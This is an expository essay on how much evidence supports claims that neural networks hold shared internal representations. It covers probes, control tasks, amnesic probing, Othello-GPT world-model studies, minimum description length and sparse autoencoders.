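# Evidence standards for claims of structured internal organisation in neural networks

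## What does it mean to say that a network is organised inside?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce them. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network carries out, and nobody can see it just by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton and Jeffrey Elman examined what small networks had learned to represent internally.

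Many findings in the field are claims that a network represents some fact about its input, computes that fact in a specific place, and uses the result in several later computations. These claims can mean quite different things, and some of the meanings need far more evidence than others.

### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes a new list to the next. The list at a given layer for a given input is called the hidden state, and the numbers in it are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate hidden state for every token at every layer. A claim about "the hidden state" therefore needs to specify the layer and the token position.

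A transformer's layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Write x_0 for the numbers that stand for the token itself, a_k for what the attention heads of layer k add and m_k for what its MLP block adds. Then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer n is

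x_n = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_n + m_n).

The residual stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that layers write to and later layers read from.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these as weights to mix information from those positions. It then adds the mixture to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It expands the hidden state into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components, which are parts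 of the network that a researcher can study or alter separately.

A direction can also be a component. In GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position, so each hidden state is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of 768 coefficients. To read the state along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds the products. Several directions together span a subspace. Researchers look for directions because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons are more plausible as natural units, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. However, Barez and colleagues note that a single neuron often responds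 to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

A consumer is a later computation that reads a given hidden state. Each head or neuron reads only what lies along the directions that its own weights single out, so two components can share the residual stream and never interact. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured for seven models how well the directions that each component writes line up with the directions that each later component reads. Between 70 and 89 per cent of pairs of attention heads were far from chance alignment, some well above it and others well below. Wang separates the channels that the weights make available from the traffic that flows on actual inputs. Alignment therefore shows only that a component could be a consumer, and whether it is one depends on what happens in ordinary runs.

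### Two networks that give the same answers

The following two networks are a constructed example, much simpler than any that anyone would train. Each network reads a bit z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Later it receives a request either to report z or to compare z with a new bit b and answer 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. In between, its only memory is its hidden state, a list of four numbers (h1, h2, h3, h4).

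| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (z, 0, 0, 0) | (z, z, 0, 0) |
| Reporting computes | h1 | h1 |
| Comparing computes | h1 + b − 2·h1·b | h2 + b − 2·h2·b |

The expression in the last row equals 1 exactly when its two bits differ. Both networks correctly answer all six possible questions, two for reporting and four for comparing, so questioning alone cannot tell them apart. But if an experimenter flips h1 in the middle of a run, network A gets both kinds of question wrong, while network B misreports z but still compares correctly, because it uses h2 for comparing.

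Network A has causal reuse, meaning that two or more consumers depend on the same internal state or component in ordinary runs. In Network B, each of the two consumers has its own copy.

The definition is uninformative unless the claim names the part in question. On the coarsest view, both of B's operations read the same list of four numbers, and every component of a transformer reads from the same residual stream. Reuse in that sense is true of all transformers, so it does not distinguish one from another. The claim also needs to name the layer, because Network B might compute z once in an earlier layer and then copy it into two places, in which case that layer would hold a shared state after all.

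### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a network "represents" z, or "has a state for" z, could mean any of the following.

1. Presence: the state carries the information, so that anyone who saw the state could tell z better than by guessing.
2. Influence: altering the state changes the output.
3. Natural use: the network relies on the state in ordinary runs, when no experimenter is interfering.
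4. Causal reuse: several consumers rely on that same state.
5. Uniqueness: this is the only correct description of how the network is organised.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. If we rewire network B so that both operations read h1, its second number is still a perfect copy of z, but nothing reads it. People who study brains and minds have also considered this gap. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a state that carries information, one whose information is relevant to the system's goals, one whose information is in a format that later stages could process, and one that the system actually uses. Their example of information in a poor format is the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them much further before a simple readout could extract it. Harding drew a similar distinction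 for language models in 2023, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out two of the criteria, that the activations must carry information about a property and that the system must use that information to perform its task. The philosopher Nicholas Shea likewise emphasises the downstream consumers of a representation, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats as a reason to study the mechanisms of language models and not only their statistics.

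A state can also have influence without being used as a record of z, which is easier to overlook. Suppose network A has a new reporting operation that computes h1 + h3. Since h3 is 0 in every ordinary run, the answers stay right. An experimenter who sets h3 to 1 while z is 0 will see the report change from 0 to 1, and may well conclude that the network stores z in h3, even though h3 never carries any information about z. So the five claims do not nest perfectly, because a state can have influence without presence. But reuse does require use, and using a state as a record of z requires that the state carry information about z.

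Uniqueness differs from the other claims in being about the evidence as much as the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms for it from statistics in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be told apart with the available interactions. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if the evidence determines which class is correct, even if it doesn't determine which member of the class is true. Six correct answers put A and B in the same class, and flipping h1 separates them. But flipping h1 would not separate A from a network in which the comparison step reads a copy of h1 made one layer later. To claim uniqueness is to claim that every such alternative has been ruled out. The usual tests differ considerably in which of the five claims they can support.

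### How the wording drifts

Researchers who claim more than they have found usually do so unintentionally, through their wording. In a hypothetical paper on why a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from hidden states, and find that it can predict refusals from one layer. They write that the chatbot "represents refusal" at that layer. When adding the probe's direction to the hidden state makes the chatbot refuse a harmless request, they write that the direction "controls" refusal. In the discussion section, they write that the chatbot "decides whether to refuse by consulting" the direction, although the experiments only read or altered hidden states. The abstract mentions a shared refusal state behind the chatbot's answers on weapons, malware and drugs, but the researchers pooled the three topics and never tested whether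 they go through the same state. The title calls it "the refusal mechanism". The experiments bear directly on only the first two of these five claims.

Joshi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to refusal. A successful prediction justifies saying that refusal is decodable from the layer, and a successful intervention justifies saying that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither justifies calling what was found "the" refusal mechanism, as if it were the only one. Barez and colleagues make the same point about a real direction, published in 2024, that steers a model towards or away from refusing. Other structures in other layers may matter just as much, and nobody may have found them yet. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, summarises the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used", where "attributed" means that a few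 components seem to account for most of an effect. Everyday phrases such as "the model knows why it answered" blur these distinctions.

Several tests can suggest that a component has a particular role without establishing it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that add or subtract clock times. Setting the output of five attention heads to zero (an ablation, the removal of a component's contribution) cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Across the kinds of question tested, simple classifiers could identify the kind from such sets of five heads with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy. Restoring the leading head's normal activations over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it. It would be natural to conclude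 from these results that the head holds the operation to be performed.

Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. If the head held "add", this should have made the addition answer more likely, and it did, by 1.209 nats. But activations from a control question that required subtraction, like the target, raised the addition answer by 1.338 nats. The head therefore carried something broad about the prompt. This result covers one head in one model, and leaves open whether another component holds the operation in a form that can be copied between prompts. It does show that three favourable results about the same head can all be correct while the obvious interpretation of them is wrong.

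### Four ways to organise the same ability

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways a network can supply a fact that several operations need.

In a shared organisation, all the operations use one state, and the choice of operation makes a difference only when that state is read. Network A is the minimal example. In a local organisation, each operation has its own private state, as in network B. A mixed organisation has both shared and private states. For example, comparing might read a shared h1 on some inputs and a private h2 on others, with a gate to choose between them. In a distributed organisation, the information is spread over several components, with no single bottleneck through which everything has to pass. A small version could store (z, z, z, 0) and have each operation take a majority vote of the first three numbers, so that flipping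 any one of them would leave every answer correct.

Distributed organisation is hard to identify for two reasons. First, a code can look distributed only because we chose the wrong axes. Suppose we replace A's hidden state with (z/2, z/2, z/2, z/2) and let both operations read half the sum of the four numbers, which still equals z. Each number now contributes a part, but this is network A after a rotation, with one shared direction in place of one shared number. Second, the description depends on the size of the unit. In the majority-vote network, both operations can do without any single number, but they depend on the state formed by all three. Researchers therefore have to specify the unit before claiming that organisation is shared or distributed, because opposite descriptions of the same network can both be correct if they use different units.

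Ma and colleagues keep their claim narrow for related reasons. They ask whether one shared state accounts for a chosen set of operations better than the three alternatives do, and they do not claim to have found a single workspace through which a language model does all its computing. The comparison matters because an engineer who prefers tidy designs would build network A and might assume that training does the same, when sometimes it does not.

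In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would have been enough for both. After training, the researchers identified the weights needed for the first pair and deleted them. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input step by step, accuracy on the first pair fell to 2 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100 per cent. A plain feedforward network kept 94 per cent accuracy on the second pair. Both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. These were small networks on an artificial task, and the finding concerns shared weights, not shared hidden states, but it means we cannot presume that a network will use a common part for identical work.

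Transformers also have reason to duplicate computations because information flows through their layers in one direction, so earlier components can't use results from later ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head may have to compute something that the network also computes at another position, because the result appears there only in a later layer. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", an ordinary program would store each person's relations once and call the same lookup function twice. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps may have passed the layers that store the facts by the time it has identified the mother.

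Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on two-step questions about up to 250,000 invented people and estimated how much information each network had stored. The estimates best fit networks that learn every fact twice, once for each step. This evidence is not conclusive on its own, because it assumes a capacity of about two bits per parameter, and the researchers' own networks came out closer to 1.6 on single-step questions. Errors on questions withheld from training also suggested that the networks learned facts separately for each step, since they could use a fact in a given step only if training had included it in that step. The researchers also trained probes to find the intermediate answer, such as Bob's mother, in the same networks' hidden states, but the probes failed to recover it.

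## What does it show that a property can be read from the hidden states?

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose trained probes that failed, but published probes more often succeed. Both results are hard to interpret, because a probe is a trained model, and its score depends on the probe and the input as well as the network.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. She labels each state with the property of interest, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the state, without changing the network's weights, and measures the classifier's accuracy on inputs left out of its training.

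The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W holds one row of weights per label, b is a list of constants, and softmax converts the results to positive numbers that sum to one. A non-linear probe adds a small layer of its own, p = softmax(W₂·g(W₁·h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. It can detect combinations of activations that no weighted sum captures.

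Network A stores z as (z, 0, 0, 0) and network B stores it as (z, z, 0, 0). The rule "answer 1 if h1 is above 0.5" reads z from both without error. A probe trained on B might spread its weight over h1 and h2, but that would not show that B's two operations each read their own copy. The same probe would result if both operations read h1 and nothing read h2. A probe is trained only on hidden states and labels, so what the network does with the state afterwards does not affect the probe's score.

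### Where the accuracy comes from

A high score is weak evidence about the network if the probe itself learned to compute the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the whole input. In a language model, for instance, the probe may identify a word from its hidden state and then output the label it has memorised for that word.

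Their remedy is a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The network cannot have learned these tags from language, so the probe has to memorise them. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a non-linear probe scored 97.3 per cent on real tags and 92.8 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags but only 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. Cutting the non-linear probe's inner layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

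Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object to control tasks because giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task unlike language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and because pure memorising solves it best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, although other experiments in the paper suggested that the method was selective. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

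Researchers still use control tasks, and the better controls target a specific shortcut that a probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into a run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

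The input can also explain a high score. A network computes its hidden states from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the input does, and sometimes the input gives the property away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every score against a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

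share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg re-examined a study in which probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from a chatbot's hidden states with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only which words and letter sequences occurred in the conversation scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy does not show whether the chatbot represents them.

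Some other claims held up. Garg examined probes trained to tell true from false statements comparing numbers. Other researchers had already tested these probes on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 97 per cent on the translations, while a classifier given only the wording fell to chance. Testing a probe on material with different surface cues is therefore a useful check that takes little effort.

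### Information that the network does not need

Even if a probe passes these checks, the network may not use the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied, yet a probe read tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data.

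Much of this information came from the word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. In a related comparison, starting from random embeddings cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. But inherited embeddings cannot be the whole explanation. In an artificial task about the first letters of strings, the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

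Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the final hidden states of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states. Because deleting any directions may do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

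| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

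BERT's word accuracy before removal was about 94 per cent. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but not needed, because probes could read them well and BERT performed no worse without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property reduced BERT's performance, though six is a small sample.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter a great deal, because removing them caused a loss of 87 points. The random control weakens this evidence, since deleting 738 random dimensions of BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state was nearly as destructive. The evidence for coarse part of speech is much better, with a loss of 32 points against about 4 for random deletion. The results for phrase boundaries also apply only to the final layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries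 earlier, and removing them did reduce performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points when the word to be predicted was hidden.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case for a structured internal state comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, such as "C5, D6", without the rules or any depiction of the board.

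The trained network, Othello-GPT, gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves erred only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. The network seemed to encode the board non-linearly. A sceptic could reply that the non-linear probe had computed the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern.

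Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by adjusting its activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, then letting the network continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is far stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the network predicted the legal moves with few errors even on boards it had never encountered in training.

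Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the non-linearity came from how the discs had been labelled. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75 per cent for one trained on colours.

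A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Converting ownership into colour therefore requires comparing two bits, as networks A and B do with z and b, and no single weighted sum can do that. The first linear probes failed at this conversion rather than at finding the board state.

Garg set a floor with a classifier that used a record of who had placed each disc but ignored later changes of colour. It scored 80 per cent at labelling squares black, white or empty. The linear colour probe scored 74 per cent in Garg's replication, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks captures. When discs were labelled as own or opposing instead, the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe scored 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

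The linear description also made the network easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 with no edit. They erased a disc by pushing the state in the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per case.

### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full correct board, and that this became more common towards the end. A common summary of this work, that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves, is therefore incomplete, though it appears in later papers such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Edits to the board still worked in those late positions. Nanda and colleagues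 suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, including simpler ones that suffice when few squares are empty.

Whether this deserves the name "world model" depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer one that researchers can test. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the input it produces, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into a hidden state. The hidden state contains a world model if some simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers a simple description φ of the world:

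g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

This alone is too easy to satisfy, so they add three conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the description from the input. It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the network's output, which excludes a world model that no later part of the network uses.

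Othello-GPT fits this definition well. Garg's floor supports the first condition, the fact that different boards can have the same legal moves supports the second, and the edits support the third. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate matches, and they say that Othello-GPT uses brittle heuristics alongside its world model. A network can therefore meet their definition even if its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

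Other researchers disagree about how much the evidence establishes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. The result shows that the finding is not limited to one architecture, but it adds more evidence that board information is present in the hidden states than that the models use it.

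Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead tested how a network generalises. They reasoned that a network that has learned to represent games in terms of boards should also generalise in terms of boards when it learns something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and examined its answers on others. One score measures whether two move sequences that lead to the same board get the same answer, and a second measures whether sequences that lead to different boards get different answers. A perfect score is 1 on both.

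A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. The trained networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks generalise from the set of legal moves more than from the board. They found a similar gap in a transformer they trained on planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

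These results are compatible with the successful edits. The edits concern how Othello-GPT picks its moves, while Vafa and colleagues measured what further training builds on. A network could use the board to pick moves and still learn new tasks more easily from something else. Their results do undermine the inference that if a network represents the board, anything else it learns about Othello will use that representation. Vafa and colleagues also note that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, in which case a standard probe cannot reveal which one the network uses.

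The training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding that a version of the model trained on real championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The paper's own linear probes separate legal from illegal moves in the version trained on random games, but it leaves open whether the directions those probes found have any causal role.

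### What a failed probe shows, and why reuse stays open

Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one. If a property is absent from a hidden state, nothing that reads only that state can use it. But absence is hard to establish. Elazar and colleagues write that a network cannot use information that a probe predicts only at chance, but this is true only of an ideal probe. Suppose a hidden state encodes a binary property z using two bits: a random bit r, and a second bit that is 1 when z differs from r. A linear probe for z would do no better than chance, while a small non-linear probe would recover z perfectly, and so could a later layer of the network. A failed probe therefore rules out only what probes of that kind could have learned from that layer and position with that much training data. The failure that Johnston, Sanz and Belrose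 report has the same limits.

A successful probe shows that a property is present in the hidden states, but it cannot show that several computations use the same representation of that property, even when researchers use the probe to guide an edit. Changing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal board alters the legality of several moves, and the model's predictions change to match. This doesn't establish that the computations behind those moves use one shared board, because Li and colleagues edited every layer from the fourth onwards, and Nanda and colleagues added their directions at every layer. If different computations relied on separate copies of the board in different layers, these edits would have changed all the copies together.

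Network B has the same problem within a single layer. A linear probe trained on it will typically give h1 and h2 equal weight. Pushing the state along the probe's direction changes both h1 and h2, so reporting and comparing both go wrong, as in network A. Amnesic probing deletes both copies and also breaks both operations. Flipping h1 alone would distinguish the two networks, but the probe's accuracy gives a researcher no reason to try it.

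## What does it show that a network's states can be compressed?

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much the probe had to learn to reach it. One probe may learn a simple rule from a few examples, while another, equally accurate, has to memorise an answer for every word. Description length measures this difference. It is the number of bits needed to transmit data together with the model that encodes them.

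According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the minimum description length principle dates from a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen and treats the shortest description of the data as the best explanation of them. The argument for it is that few strings have short descriptions. Under any code fixed in advance, fewer than one in 500 of all 1,000-bit strings can be described in 990 bits or fewer, because there are far fewer descriptions of that length than there are strings. A 1,000-bit string that can be described in 50 bits therefore almost certainly contains some regularity, such as a repeating pattern. Researchers apply the same reasoning to hidden states, weights and behaviour, and take a short description as a sign of structure.

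### How to count the bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of hidden states, and the sender wants to transmit the label of each one. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code spends −log2 p bits on that label. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15. But the receiver needs the model too. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model first and the labels second:

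L = L(model) + L(labels | model), where L(labels | model) = −Σ log2 p(y_i | h_i).

Encoding 1,000 evenly balanced binary labels without a model takes 1,000 bits. A 50-bit rule that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces the total to about 202 bits, with 50 for the rule and 152 for the labels. A lookup table predicts every label perfectly, but storing it takes 1,000 bits, so it gives no compression.

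A probe can have millions of weights, and sending them all at full precision would take far more bits than the rest of the message. With the variational code, the sender transmits each weight only as precisely as good predictions require. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and the number of bits needed to send the model depends on how far the trained weights depart from that prior.

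The prequential code, also known as the online code, avoids sending weights altogether. Both sides start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost, and both sides train on it. The sender then uses the trained model to encode the second block, both sides train again on the two blocks together, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks D_1 to D_B,

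L = |D_1|·log2 K − Σ log2 p_<b(labels in D_b | hidden states in D_b), summed over b = 2, …, B,

where p_<b is the model after training only on the blocks before b. Here is a made-up example with 16 binary labels for each of two properties:

| Block | Labels | Property 1: probability of each correct label | Bits | Property 2: probability of each correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
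| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.37 | | 7.54 |

After training on all 16 examples, a probe might be equally accurate on both properties. The second property still takes more than twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples before it could predict anything.

### Description-length probing

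Voita and Titov applied both codes to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random part-of-speech tags on ELMo. The code lengths below are prequential and are given in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
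|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags because a word's embedding identifies the word, which determines its random tag but not always its real one. The random tags still take many more bits, because the probe has to learn them word by word. The variational code gave a similar result, 163 for the real tags against 267 for the random ones. It also removed units that the probe did not need. Of the 1,000 units in each of the probe's two inner layers, 33 and 49 remained for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

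Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe small enough to separate the two tasks. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at layer 0, and accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight of them, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also distinguished a trained network from a partly random one more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random ones, accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

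Description-length probing shows whether a probe can easily extract a property from hidden states or has to memorise it. But like probe accuracy, description length depends only on the hidden states and labels, so it cannot show whether the network uses the property.

### Rewriting hidden states with a dictionary

A probe requires a researcher to choose a property and supply labels. A sparse autoencoder requires neither. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

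h ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_D·d_D.

Here d_1 to d_D are the directions, b is a constant, and almost all of the coefficients f are zero for any given state. Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many non-zero coefficients. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents and interpret each one by examining the inputs that activate it.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each hidden state, lists which latents are active and how strongly. If L0 latents are active out of D, and each coefficient takes B bits, a state costs at most about

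L0 × (B + log2 D).

An existing GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active at a time. Sending the indices and coefficients of the active latents takes 1,405 bits per token, at 7 bits per coefficient. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the dictionary, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the hidden states.

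The sparsest possible dictionary would have an entry for every sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one latent was active at a time. The paper gives the description length as 13,993 bits per token, but that figure comes from multiplying 7 by 1,999 when the formula adds them. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits. The ordinary dictionary still needs fewer bits per token, and the enormous one would also take an astronomical number of bits to transmit.

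A sparser dictionary therefore does not always give a shorter description. Suppose 10 per cent of hidden states contain "blue" and 10 per cent contain "square", independently. With one latent for each concept, recording which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per state. A dictionary with separate latents for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square" has fewer active latents on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20, but needs 0.954 bits. If the two concepts nearly always occur together, so that 9 per cent of states contain both, the second dictionary needs only 0.598 bits, and the combined latent shortens the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description used latents that resembled pen strokes, while sparser dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits.

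If dictionaries revealed the network's own units, larger ones should add detail without changing the units already found. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding such latents to the smallest dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

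Larger dictionaries also combined things that smaller ones kept apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. It accounted for 55 per cent of their variance, and many of the pieces were interpretable. For example, the pieces of a latent for Albert Einstein included ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

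The choice of dictionary size is a serious problem for claims about reuse, because a researcher could call the same network shared or local depending on that choice. If the dictionary has separate latents for colours and shapes, the network's responses to blue squares and blue circles both involve the "blue" latent, but if it has one latent for each combination, the two responses have no latent in common.

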